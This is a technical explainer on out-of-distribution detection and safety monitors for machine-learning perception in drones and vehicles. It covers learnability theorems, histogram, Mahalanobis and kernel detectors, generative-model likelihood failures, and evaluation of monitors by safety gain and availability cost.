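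The result holds even for a metric that uses perfect knowledge of the training distribution, such as the probability density of the input, which is high where inputs are common. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with points whose two coordinates are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so the density depends only on the distance from the centre. They move every point to a diagonal line without changing its distance from the centre, for example from (0.6, 0.8) to about (0.71, 0.71). The points now form a line instead of a round cloud, but the distribution of their densities is unchanged.

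This proves that undetectable changes exist, not that they are likely in practice. Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers have to specify which changes matter before they can compare detectors. Models trained to estimate the probability of photographs of animals and vehicles had given higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers. Zhang and colleagues attribute some well-known failures like this instead to errors in the models' estimates, and argue that these errors could be very small.

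Suppose there are a million possible normal images, all equally likely, and 10,000 others that never occur. A model spreads 1% of the total probability evenly over those 10,000 and the other 99% evenly over the normal images. Each abnormal image has a probability of 1 in a million, slightly more than the 0.99 in a million for each normal image. The model looks excellent because 99% of the images it generates are normal, but it assigns every abnormal image a higher probability than any normal one.

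A second result concerns overlap. If an input can come from either distribution, no method can classify single inputs without error. In the earlier example of a drone that gradually flies higher, every altitude bin contains frames from both the training flights and the higher flights. Suppose half the frames come from each. If p and q are the shares of the two groups in each bin, the lowest possible error for a rule that uses the bins is

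½ · (1 − ½ Σ |p − q|) = ½ · (1 − 0.16) = 42%

A coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time, so a window is much better for detecting this drift than a single frame.

### Can a detector learn from normal data alone?

Engineers usually have plenty of normal data but few or no OOD examples. Fang, Li and colleagues asked when normal data alone is enough in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extended version of a 2022 conference paper. They call detection learnable if some method, given only normal examples, gets as close as desired to the best detector in a chosen class as the number of examples grows. The same rate of improvement must hold for every pair of normal and OOD distributions under consideration.

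If those distributions can be anything, detection is not learnable for any class with at least two different detectors. This is again because the distributions can overlap, so the same input can be normal or OOD.

Fang and colleagues prove that detection can be impossible to learn even without overlap, for classes of detectors that meet three conditions. Every possible input has at least one detector in the class that rejects it. There is no limit to how many different inputs a detector can accept. The class also has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that its detectors can accept and reject in every possible combination. Altitude ranges meet all three conditions. Their VC dimension is 2, because no range can accept the lowest and highest of three altitudes while rejecting the middle one.

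The earlier example of training flights at two heights illustrates the problem. Half the training images came from 20–30 m and half from 40–50 m. Suppose half the inputs in operation are OOD, and the detector has to accept a single range:

| Accepted range | Error if OOD inputs come from 30–40 m | Error if OOD inputs come from above 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| 20–50 m | 50% | 0% |
| 20–30 m | 25% | 25% |

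The best choice depends on where the out-of-distribution inputs come from. The training data are the same in both cases, so even a million more normal images would not help us choose.

A histogram does better because it can accept both groups and reject the gap between them. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable when normal and OOD inputs don't overlap, provided that the number of possible inputs is finite and the class of detectors contains nearly every possible one. A histogram with six fixed bins meets these conditions if each bin counts as one input, since there are only 64 ways to accept or reject six bins. But the guarantee then requires that OOD values never share a bin with normal ones. Reducing an image to a binned brightness makes the learning problem easy, but upside-down images break this requirement because they share bins with upright ones.

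Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic about what is possible under reasonable assumptions. They relax the definition of learnability so that the number of examples needed can depend on the distribution, and they allow any detector, not just those in a limited class.

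Ruling out overlap is still not enough. If 10% of inputs are OOD, no method can guarantee an expected error below 9% for every pair of distributions, and simply accepting everything gives an error of 10%. Further assumptions make a large difference:

| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Learnable in general? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| OOD inputs are more than a known distance from normal ones | Yes |
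| The normal or the OOD distribution has a density that changes smoothly, within known limits | Yes |
| Normal values of a single number form an unbroken range | Yes |
| Normal values of two or more numbers form a convex region (one without dents or holes) | No |
| The same convex region, and the normal distribution has a density | Yes |

If OOD inputs are known to lie more than a certain distance from normal ones, a monitor can accept everything within that distance of a training example. If OOD altitudes are always more than 2 m from normal ones, a monitor that accepts altitudes within 2 m of a training image's altitude will never accept an OOD altitude. It will wrongly reject some normal altitudes at first, but fewer as the training data cover more of the normal range.

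The range rule is enough for a single number with an unbroken range, because a range has only two ends. Garov and Chaudhuri explain why the rule's equivalent for two numbers can fail. Suppose nearly all normal inputs lie on the edge of a circle. The accepted region is bounded by straight lines between recorded points, and these lines cut across the inside of the circle. Almost every new point on the edge therefore falls outside the region, however many points the engineers record.

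An assumption about distance concerns inputs that nobody has collected, so the training data cannot confirm it. Data from operation may not show whether it holds either. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), which studies detectors that update themselves during use, constructs two situations that produce identical streams of unlabelled inputs. In one, the normal data have drifted harmlessly, while in the other they are mixed with outliers that look exactly like rare normal inputs. Similarly, a rise in dark images from a drone could mean that it is flying more often at dusk or that its camera is failing. If the camera is failing, a detector that treats all the new images as normal would gradually learn to accept the faulty images.

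Li and colleagues argue that OOD detection is not fundamentally difficult. In their view, a dog is easy to tell from a truck, and existing detectors fail because they rely on models that never learned the difference. This is compatible with the impossibility theorems because those cover every conceivable distribution, including ones that may never occur. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and common tests have properties that make detection easier, such as a clear gap between normal and OOD inputs.

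*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 image classifiers that shared an architecture, using eight sets of OOD images. No detector was best in every case, and the results depended strongly on both the detector and how the classifier had been trained.

Training a detector on OOD examples can help when engineers have them. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) derives an upper bound on the error of a detector trained this way. One term in the bound grows with the difference between the training data, including the OOD examples, and the inputs that occur in operation. Photographs taken through tape are therefore good training examples for detecting a dirty lens, but the bound is much looser for a camera with its colours swapped.

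## Can several metrics be combined without losing the method's simplicity?

Engineers can combine a handful of metrics and still have a monitor that people can inspect, if the rule for combining them is simple. The easiest rule is to check each metric against its own histogram. This misses inputs whose metric values are each normal but never occur together in the training data.

### When two normal values make an abnormal pair

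Suppose a drone makes all its training flights in clear weather, so its images are brighter when the sun is higher. Engineers record the sun's height and the brightness of each image. They standardise both metrics by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, so a value of 1.5 means 1.5 standard deviations above average. The correlation between the two metrics is 0.9, where 1 would mean that either one determines the other.

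Two new images were both taken under a high sun (1.5 standard deviations above the training average). One is bright (1.5) and the other is dim (−1.5), perhaps because the lens is dirty. If each metric follows a normal distribution, about 13% of training images are at least this far from its average, so both images pass both checks, even though the training data contain almost no dim images taken under a high sun.

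The Mahalanobis distance, which the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936, takes the correlation into account. For an input with metric values x, its square is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where μ holds the averages and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each metric varies and how each pair varies together. For two standardised metrics with correlation ρ, this becomes

D² = (z₁ + z₂)² / (2 + 2ρ) + (z₁ − z₂)² / (2 − 2ρ)

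The denominators are the variances of the sum and the difference. With a correlation of 0.9, these are 3.8 and 0.2, so a difference counts 19 times as heavily as an equally large sum.

| Image | Sum | Difference | D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| High sun, bright (1.5, 1.5) | 3 | 0 | 9 / 3.8 = 2.4 |
| High sun, dim (1.5, −1.5) | 0 | 3 | 9 / 0.2 = 45 |

If the two metrics are jointly Gaussian (their values form a single bell-shaped cloud), D² exceeds a value d with probability e^(−d/2). A cut-off of 9.2 therefore accepts 99% of normal images. About 31% of normal images have a larger D² than the bright image, while only about one in six billion have a larger D² than the dim one.

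The distance requires only averages and covariances, but the cut-off of 9.2 depends on the Gaussian assumption. Islam (2025), in *Extended Histogram-based Outlier Score (EHBOS)*, warns that statistical methods of this kind do badly when the data break their assumptions. A conformal threshold avoids the Gaussian assumption, but the accepted region is still an ellipse around the average, even if the average lies in a gap in the training data.

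Metrics that duplicate each other cause a different problem. If engineers include altitude in both metres and feet, the covariance matrix has no inverse. If rounding makes the two values differ slightly, the inverse exists, but a tiny rounding error can produce a very large distance.

### Why a joint histogram runs out of data

A joint histogram counts combinations of values directly, so it needs no assumption about the shape of their distribution. Two metrics with ten bins each give 100 cells, and the cell for dim images under a high sun would be empty. Four such metrics give 10,000 cells. Dario and colleagues trained their runway network on 6,410 images, so at least 3,590 of those cells would be empty.

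If all 10,000 cells were equally likely, a new normal image would fall in an empty one about 53% of the time. Real metrics are correlated, so images occupy fewer cells and this would happen less often, but many of the occupied cells would hold only one or two images. Using three bins per metric reduces the number of cells to 81, with an average of about 79 images in each. Each bin then covers a third of the metric's range, which may be too coarse to reveal a fault.

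One compromise is a joint histogram for each pair of metrics. Four metrics form six pairs, and each of the 100 cells in a pair's histogram would hold 64 images on average. Pairs are enough to detect the dim image, but not a combination that is unusual only across three metrics.

### Adding up separate histograms

The simplest way to combine metrics is to reject an input if any one of them is unusual. Engineers have to allow each metric fewer false alarms to control the combined rate, but every alarm comes with a reason, such as "brightness too low".

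The drawback is a large accepted region. In the sun and brightness example, limits that reject at most 1% of normal images overall form a square with about two and a half times the area of the 99% ellipse. Most of the extra area is in the two corners where one metric is high and the other is low.

Goldstein and Dengel (2012), in *Histogram-based Outlier Score (HBOS)*, add up the evidence from all the metrics instead. Their method scales each histogram so that its tallest bin has a height of 1, then calculates

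HBOS(x) = Σ log(1 / height of the bin that holds metric i)

Suppose one image falls in bins of height 0.1 on all four metrics. Using logarithms to base 10, its HBOS score is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. Another image is perfectly typical (height 1) on three metrics but has a height of 0.001 on the fourth, so it scores 3. A rule that rejects any image with a height below 0.01 would reject only the second image, whereas HBOS ranks the first as more unusual. HBOS can therefore detect an input that is slightly odd in several ways.

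Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying frequencies, which is correct only if the metrics are independent. In the sun and brightness example, HBOS gives the bright and dim images the same score, 2.25 with natural logarithms. It can also count one oddity several times. For example, a dim image may have low entropy and few edges simply because it is dim.

HBOS was designed to score the same records that make up its histograms, so every record's bin contains at least that record. In a monitor, a new input can fall in an empty bin, which makes the score infinite. Engineers can either reject the input or set a minimum bin height to keep the score finite.

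The main attraction of HBOS is speed. In Goldstein and Dengel's tests, it took 38 seconds on a million records with 15 features each, while the local outlier factor, which compares each record with its neighbours, took almost 24 hours. On pen strokes from handwritten digits, HBOS had an AUROC of 0.92 for outliers far from all the other data, but only 0.77 for outliers that were unusual only compared with their neighbours. A detector using the distance to the nearest neighbours scored about 0.99 on both.

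Islam's extension, EHBOS, adds the pair histograms described above and averages their score with the original one. In a test on 17 data sets, AUROC improved on ten, fell on six and stayed the same on one:

| Data set | HBOS | EHBOS |
|---|---|---|
| Glass | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Cardio | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Lympho | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| MNIST | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Optdigits | 0.83 | 0.63 |

Some of the losses are as large as the best gains, although Islam describes them as slight, and the average over all 17 sets is almost unchanged (0.785 before and 0.779 after). Sparse cells may partly explain the losses. The MNIST data have 100 features and therefore 4,950 pair histograms, many of which may contribute only noise. A monitor with four metrics has only six pair histograms, so engineers can examine each one and keep those that show a real dependence.

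### Histograms of random mixtures

*Loda* (Pevný, 2016) captures dependence between metrics using only one-dimensional histograms. The method computes many random weighted sums of the metrics, makes a histogram of each, and averages the logarithms of the frequencies across the histograms.

For example, one random mixture might be 0.8 × brightness − 0.6 × sun height. For the dim image, this is −2.1, which is 5.7 standard deviations from the average. For the bright image, it is 0.3, or 0.8 standard deviations from the average. Another mixture, 0.8 × brightness + 0.6 × sun height, would miss the dim image. About 27% of all possible mixtures of the two metrics put the dim image more than three standard deviations from the average, so a few dozen random mixtures almost certainly include several that detect it.

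Loda can still work when a sensor fails, by leaving out the mixtures that use it. It can also suggest which metric caused an alarm by comparing the scores of mixtures that include a metric with the scores of those that don't. This explanation is weaker than one from a single histogram because it relies on a statistical comparison of many scores. Pevný tested Loda on 36 data sets and found that it did as well as or better than the leading detectors of the time.

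*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) later compared 14 detectors that learn without labelled anomalies. Across 57 data sets, none was significantly better than the others, and some neural-network detectors did worse than much simpler methods.

One of their experiments is relevant to correlated metrics. They generated anomalies in which each feature kept its usual distribution but no longer depended on the others. The best detector for these anomalies used the distance to the nearest training examples. HBOS cannot recognise them because it treats each feature separately, which is also why it was among the fastest methods.

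They also found that adding irrelevant features, up to half the original number, could reduce the performance of detectors that don't use labels by as much as 10%. An extra metric unrelated to the likely faults can therefore make a combined score worse.

### Drawing a boundary around the data

Another approach is to reject every input outside a region that contains the training data. The convex hull, the tightest convex boundary around the training points, can exclude the dim image because a narrow diagonal cloud of points has a narrow diagonal hull.

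A hull is one kind of convex polytope, which is a region defined by a list of linear inequalities. Engineers can also write such inequalities themselves, for example "standardised brightness must be at least the standardised sun height minus 1.5". These inequalities are easy to review and to check in operation. Approximating a curved limit takes many inequalities, and a region with a gap needs several polytopes.

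A hull derived from data fills every gap in that data, including the dangerous one in the collision-avoidance example. Christensen and colleagues designed their kernel method to avoid this.

Their method places a smooth bump, called a kernel, on each training record. The record is then called an anchor. For anchor xᵢ, the affinity of a new input x is

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ))

This is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The exponent contains a squared Mahalanobis distance, measured from one anchor instead of from the average of all the data. The total affinity combines the anchors:

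α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x))

If two anchors have affinities of 0.5 and 0.4 and all others are too far away to matter, the total is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The monitor accepts the input if the total reaches a threshold.

The width of each kernel depends on the spacing of the data. Let g be the median distance from an anchor to its nearest neighbour, and dₖ the difference between a particular anchor and its nearest neighbour on metric k. Apart from a small lower limit, the default width along that metric is

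√(ln N) · g · exp(−dₖ / 2g)

With 1,000 anchors, √(ln N) is about 2.6. For a single metric, an anchor whose neighbour is one median gap away has a width of about 1.6 median gaps, which is enough to connect the two. If the neighbour is five median gaps away, the width is about 0.2 median gaps, so an isolated faulty record adds very little to the accepted region.

Engineers can also supply examples that the monitor must reject. If the affinity at one of these examples is too high, the software repeatedly narrows the kernel that contributes most until the affinity falls below a chosen limit. In the collision-avoidance experiment, adding records from the dangerous region reduced the share of held-out points accepted there from 4.2% to 0.55%. This adjustment protects only against dangers for which engineers have examples.

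The affinity ranges from 0 to 1, but it is not a probability. For a false alarm rate of 10%, the calibrated thresholds in the collision-avoidance tests were 0.992 for vertical manoeuvres and 0.986 for horizontal ones, so both monitors would reject an input with an affinity as high as 0.95.

### How well does the kernel method work?

Christensen and colleagues compared their method with others on artificial regions, using 1,000 anchors each. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if a method ranks every point inside the true region above every point outside it. One of the alternatives was a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds.

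| Method | Square with a corner cut off | Ring | Two discs | Curved band | Five metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel method | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.856 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.984 | 0.970 | 0.854 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.882 |
| Convex hull | 0.988 | 0.901 | 0.482 | 0.332 | 0.632 |

The hull fails on the shapes with gaps or strong curves. The Gaussian mixture beats the kernel method on all five regions, and the much simpler nearest-neighbour distance is never more than 0.002 away from it. Christensen and colleagues argue that the kernel method's result is reproducible, has fixed bounds and can take known bad examples into account, but they do not claim better detection. Shuffling the training records changed the affinities by no more than about 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error, whereas the fit of a Gaussian mixture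 can depend on its random starting point. Nearest-neighbour distances are reproducible too, so any case for the kernel method's extra complexity rests mainly on its bounded score and its treatment of bad examples.

Sparse data are already a problem in the example with five metrics. Engineers might choose a fixed threshold of 0.5 by hand because it looks natural, but at that threshold the method accepted 86% of the test points outside the true region, which makes it almost useless as a monitor. A calibrated threshold corrects the false alarm rate, and in tests on three of the regions, including this one, it still excluded at least 93.6% of outside points.

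The method also handles correlated metrics poorly, because its kernels can be wider along one metric than another but can't tilt to follow a diagonal cloud of points. In one test with 100 anchors, where the true region was a narrow diagonal band, the overlap between the accepted and true regions was 0.19, with 1 being a perfect match. Tilted kernels raised it to 0.26. With 1,000 anchors, the standard kernels reached 0.81, so more data can largely make up for the wrong shape.

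On the collision-avoidance data, nearly everything the method accepted was within the known operational design domain (ODD), but it accepted at most about 65% of the test points inside that domain. The recorded flights did not cover the rest. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor should reject those points, but defining the ODD by what the method accepts would exclude many permitted conditions.

Checking an input against every anchor can be slow. The team had 622,110 anchors for vertical manoeuvres, but two random selections of 5,000 gave almost the same agreement with the known ODD. A monitor could therefore make far fewer comparisons for each input.

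### Principal components and autoencoders

All the methods so far start with metrics that people chose. With learned summaries, software derives the numbers instead, either from a long list of metrics or directly from the pixels.

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sums of the metrics that vary most. In the sun and brightness example, the first component is proportional to the sum of the two standardised metrics and accounts for 95% of the variance. The second is proportional to their difference and accounts for the other 5%. An engineer who wanted a single number might keep only the first, but the dim image has a value of exactly 0 on that component, which is the most typical value, so the fault would go undetected.

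Monitoring what the summary leaves out solves this problem. If software rebuilds the two metrics from the first component alone, the error for the dim image is 6.7 times the error's normal standard deviation. The same principle applies to whole images, but each component is then a pattern of weights over thousands of pixels and rarely corresponds to something as easy to name as brightness.

Autoencoders apply the same idea with a neural network, so they can represent curved relationships as well as straight ones. The monitor uses the difference between the original and rebuilt images as its scalar metric and compares it with a histogram. Islam notes that autoencoders capture complex interactions but need a lot of computing power and can overfit, meaning they learn accidental details of the training data. The difference can also be small for an image unlike the training data. For example,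 a plain grey image from a blocked camera is often very easy to rebuild, even if the network never saw one in training.

### When a strange image looks more likely than a familiar one

Generative models learn a probability density for whole images, so a monitor could simply reject images with a low density, or likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail badly.

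They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. Glow converts an image into a list of numbers by reversible steps, which allows an exact calculation of its likelihood. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood:

| Images | Bits per dimension |
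|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, used in training | 3.39 |
| CIFAR-10, new | 3.46 |
| House numbers | 2.39 |
| A constant image | 0.59 |

Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the difference of 1.075 bits per number between new CIFAR-10 images and house-number images adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. The model gave a typical house-number image a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image, the kind it was trained on.

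Two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way, and averaging five copies of Glow made almost no difference. Models trained on pictures of clothes also assigned higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothes. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images, so the effect was not symmetric.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result mathematically for a simplified version of Glow. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less around them, so they lie closer to the centre of the distribution, where the density is higher. When the team moved pixel values towards middle grey, the likelihood rose. Fog also reduces contrast, so a camera monitor that rejects only low likelihoods could treat a foggy image as more normal than a clear one.

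An input with many dimensions can have high density without being typical. For example, if an input consists of 3,072 independent numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, the density is highest when all of them are 0. But the sum of their squares is nearly always between about 2,850 and 3,300, so an input of all zeros would be extremely unusual.

### Repairs to likelihood

One fix is therefore to reject unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. This is the histogram method with likelihood as the scalar metric. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) developed such a test for groups of images. The test failed when Glow was trained on photographs of faces and the foreign images came from CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 images had an average likelihood closer to the training value than new photographs of faces did, so no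 threshold could reject the foreign images while accepting the faces.

Simple images tend to get high likelihoods whatever they show, so another repair, input complexity, corrects the likelihood for how well an ordinary compression program can shrink the image. Likelihood regret measures how much the likelihood would improve if part of the model were adjusted to suit a single image. A large improvement suggests that the model had not learned to represent such images. Other methods compare the likelihoods of several models or train the model with examples of outliers.

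The test data also need care. *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (2023) reports that the official training and test images of house numbers come from different distributions. This mismatch affects models trained on house numbers, but it does not explain the result for models trained on CIFAR-10, because every house-number image was out of distribution for them.

Likelihood alone is therefore not a safe default for detecting OOD images. The repaired scores can work on particular data sets, but they too have blind spots, as Zhang and colleagues proved for every metric. Engineers should treat such a score as one more scalar metric, calibrate it on held-out data and test it on the faults they expect.

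### What the extra complexity costs

The methods differ in how easily a reviewer can inspect them. With four metrics, separate ranges have eight limits. The Mahalanobis distance needs 14 numbers (four averages, four variances and six covariances) and a threshold. Six pair histograms contain 600 counts, but a person can view them as pictures. The kernel method has thousands of anchors, but an engineer can investigate an alarm by finding the nearest ones and seeing which metric differs. The engineer can't get a comparable explanation from the weights of a neural network.

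Certification is also harder for learned detectors. Christensen and colleagues left neural networks out of their comparison because a learned detector needs its own training data, safety evidence and, in a strict design process, ODD. Some monitors apply the Mahalanobis distance to the internal values of the model they protect, but these count as out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitoring.

When engineers already know that two metrics depend on each other, they can often avoid a complex method by defining a better metric. In the sun and brightness example, they can predict the standardised brightness as 0.9 times the standardised sun height and monitor the difference between actual and predicted brightness. This difference is 0.15 for the bright image and −2.85 for the dim one, which are 0.3 and 6.5 times the difference's standard deviation in magnitude. A single histogram of the difference then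 detects the fault, and the alarm is easy to interpret because it means the image is too dark for the height of the sun.

An equivalent approach is to keep a separate brightness histogram for each range of sun heights. This also fits EASA's definition of the ODD, quoted by Torens and colleagues, which allows the range of one parameter to depend on the value of another. But each histogram then has fewer images, and someone has to know about the dependence in advance. Pair histograms or nearest-neighbour distances can help engineers find dependencies during development, even if the monitor on the aircraft uses only the simpler metric.

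## Does the monitor catch the inputs on which the model fails?

The monitor catches only some of the inputs on which the model fails, because many errors occur on ordinary inputs and an unusual input does not always cause an error. When Dario and colleagues tried the four DLR image metrics on ordinary runway images, their monitor rejected wrong predictions hardly more often than correct ones. It was much better at rejecting images with heavy noise or blur, on which the network often failed.

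### Familiar inputs that fail and unfamiliar ones that don't

Guérin and colleagues argue that engineers should judge a monitor by the errors it removes. A model can be wrong on inputs like its training data and right on others, contrary to what people expect when they use out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Their classifier mistook a frog for a ship in an unaltered photograph from the same collection as the training images. It also recognised a cat in a photograph brightened by a factor of four. A good OOD monitor would accept the frog and reject the cat, so it would let through a wrong answer and discard a correct one.

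To find out how much this matters, they simulated a perfect OOD detector. They paired each of three image collections with nine sets of OOD images, which contained new categories, altered images (such as blurred ones) or adversarial attacks. Because they knew where every image came from, they could reject all the OOD images, accept the rest, and count the classifier's errors among the accepted ones. They did this with two networks, for a total of 54 tests.

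Even this perfect detector caught a median of less than 93% of the errors on the sets with new categories, and it did worse on altered images and attacks. It also rejected many altered images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

The share of errors that a perfect OOD detector catches depends on how common OOD inputs are. If π is their share, e₁ the model's error rate on them and e₀ its error rate on normal inputs, then

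share of errors caught = π·e₁ / (π·e₁ + (1 − π)·e₀)

The classifier's error rate was 6.3% on the original photographs. This table applies the formula to the brightened ones:

| Brightness factor | Error rate | Errors caught if half the images are brightened | Errors caught if 1% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.6% | 76% | 3% |
| 3 | 44.8% | 88% | 7% |
| 4 | 62.1% | 91% | 9% |

If only 1% of images are brightened, more than 90% of the errors occur on normal images, which the detector accepts by design. A test set that is half OOD can therefore make a monitor look much safer than it would be in operation.

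Guérin and colleagues also compared six published monitors by both standards and got different rankings. A monitor called Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of the classifiers' errors, but it did not stand out when they counted OOD images instead. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several other studies in which methods designed for OOD detection were poor at detecting failures.

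### A cart, a pole and a safety margin

Unfamiliar inputs can also be harmless to a machine that moves. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a standard control problem. A pole is hinged to a cart, and a small neural network pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. A run is safe if, for 20 time steps, the pole stays within 12° of vertical and the cart stays within 2.4 units of the centre.

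They measured how close each run came to failure by its safety margin:

margin = the smallest value, over all time steps, of 12 − |pole angle| and 2.4 − |cart position|

If the pole never tilts more than 5° and the cart never strays more than 0.4 units, the margin is the smaller of 7 and 2, which is 2. A negative margin means the run broke a limit.

The team then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass, simulated 100 runs for each setting, and calculated how likely each run's movements were under the distribution of normal runs. For many settings, the likelihood fell sharply but the margin stayed high, so an OOD monitor would have raised alarms about a controller that was working well. The controller still worked well when the mass changed, but it did worse as gravity increased and for a range of pole lengths.

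Lin and colleagues conclude that a monitor should predict the safety margin directly. Their monitor forecasts how the system will move and raises an alarm if that motion would break a safety limit. However, it assumes that the system's state and any obstacles are known without error. A drone that relies on a camera to find people on a landing pad does not have that knowledge.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

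Engineers need measures that count both the errors a monitor removes and the correct predictions it wastes. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three. In the simplest version, where each prediction is either right or wrong, they are shares of all inputs:

- Safety gain is the share that are wrong predictions and rejected.
- Residual hazard is the share that are wrong predictions and accepted.
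- Availability cost is the share that are correct predictions and rejected.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors on 1,000 images, and the monitor rejects 60 of the errors and 90 of the 900 correct predictions. The safety gain is 0.06, the residual hazard is 0.04, and the availability cost is 0.09. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the model's error rate, which is 0.10 here.

This monitor rejects 60% of wrong predictions and 10% of correct ones. A monitor that rejected 15% of images at random would reject about 15% of both wrong and correct predictions. A useful monitor has to reject wrong predictions at a clearly higher rate than correct ones.

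The simple version treats all errors as equally serious, but mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit is worse than reading a limit of 30 as 20. The general version scores the consequences of each prediction, and can give very different results from the simple one. In one experiment, a simulated car had to brake for a pedestrian who stepped out from between parked cars. A monitor stopped the car if the image contrast fell below a threshold or if the detector's boxes changed implausibly between frames. The team ran 53 simulations with various kinds of image damage.

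| What the team counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught about three-quarters of the frames on which the model made errors, with a low false-alarm rate. But it prevented only half of the accidents and reduced driving time by 80%. A single alarm ended the drive, so even a few false alarms among 220 frames were enough to stop the car early.

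Rejecting a correct prediction can also be dangerous. The same paper tests a monitor that checks emergency landing sites for drones. If the monitor rejects a safe site and no other is available, the drone has to come down by parachute wherever it is.

### What twelve test flights showed

The DLR flight test provides evidence from a real aircraft, although its clearest result came from fixed limits rather than histograms. Torens and colleagues flew the same route twelve times, varying the altitude, speed, camera angle and position of the mannequins. They then picked 587 of the 6,993 images at random and marked the 684 human figures in them by hand.

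They measured the detector's precision, which is the share of its boxes that match a real figure, and its recall, which is the share of figures it finds. A box matches if its intersection over union (IoU) with a hand-drawn box is at least 0.5. IoU is the area where the two boxes overlap, divided by the total area they cover.

| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
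| Only those within the altitude, speed and angle limits | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Across all flights, the detector found about 349 of the 684 figures and drew about 120 boxes that matched nothing. It was far more reliable within the operational design domain (ODD).

The two recall values also allow an estimate of how badly the detector did outside those limits. If half the figures were in images that met the limits, the detector must have found only about 15% of the others for the overall recall to be 0.51. The true split is unknown, but at least 41% of the figures must have been in images outside the limits, because otherwise the recall of 0.87 within them would have put the overall recall above 0.51.

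Such a large improvement is unlikely in normal service, because six of the twelve flights were deliberately flown outside the limits. If only 5% of figures appeared outside the limits and the detector still found 15% of those, applying the limits would raise recall from about 0.83 to 0.87. Torens and colleagues do not report how many images met the limits, so we don't know how much the limits reduce availability.

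The team tested the image metrics separately by comparing the flight that had tape over the lens to the other flights. Only the edge metric clearly separated the taped flight from the others.

This evidence comes from one flight with one fault, and the team gives no separate precision or recall for that flight. It therefore shows that the edge metric can detect this kind of blur, but not how many detection errors the monitor would have prevented. The taped flight was at 40 m and 5 m/s with the camera pointing straight down, so the fixed limits would have accepted its images.

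### Ordinary runway images

Dario and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the image metrics predict errors. They fitted a beta distribution to each of the four DLR metrics on their training images and rejected any image with at least one metric outside its limits. The 2,212 test images showed 79 runways, none of which appeared in training.

They counted a prediction as wrong if the network missed the runway or drew a box whose IoU with the true box was below 0.7. This rule is strict. A box of the right size but shifted sideways by a fifth of its width has an IoU of 0.8/1.2 = 0.67, so it counts as an error, although the DLR team's rule would have accepted it.

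The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The OOD monitor rejected 19.1% of all images, which is the sum of its safety gain (0.041, the share of all images that were misclassified and rejected) and its availability cost (0.150, the share that were correctly classified and rejected). It rejected 0.041/0.202 = 20% of the wrong predictions and 0.150/0.798 = 19% of the correct ones. It caught about 91 errors, while rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught about 85.

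Dario and colleagues also tested a monitor for the ODD, which checked the aircraft's position and attitude, and an out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor, which checked the network's internal values. The same calculation for each gives:

| Monitor | Wrong predictions rejected | Correct predictions rejected | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
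| OOD | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The OMS monitor caught almost as many errors as the OOD monitor but rejected fewer than half as many correct predictions. The published error rate of 20.2% is slightly inconsistent with the network's published recall of 0.781. Each image has exactly one runway, so that recall means the network was wrong on at least 21.9% of images. The difference is too small to affect the comparison.

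The monitors' separate safety gains nearly add up when the monitors are combined. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the monitors complement each other, but unrelated monitors would produce the same pattern even if each rejected images at random. Three independent monitors would together reject 1 − 0.77 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 51% of the errors, which is close to the actual 48%. The error rate on accepted images is a better test, and it fell by only 2.5 percentage points when all three monitors were used together.

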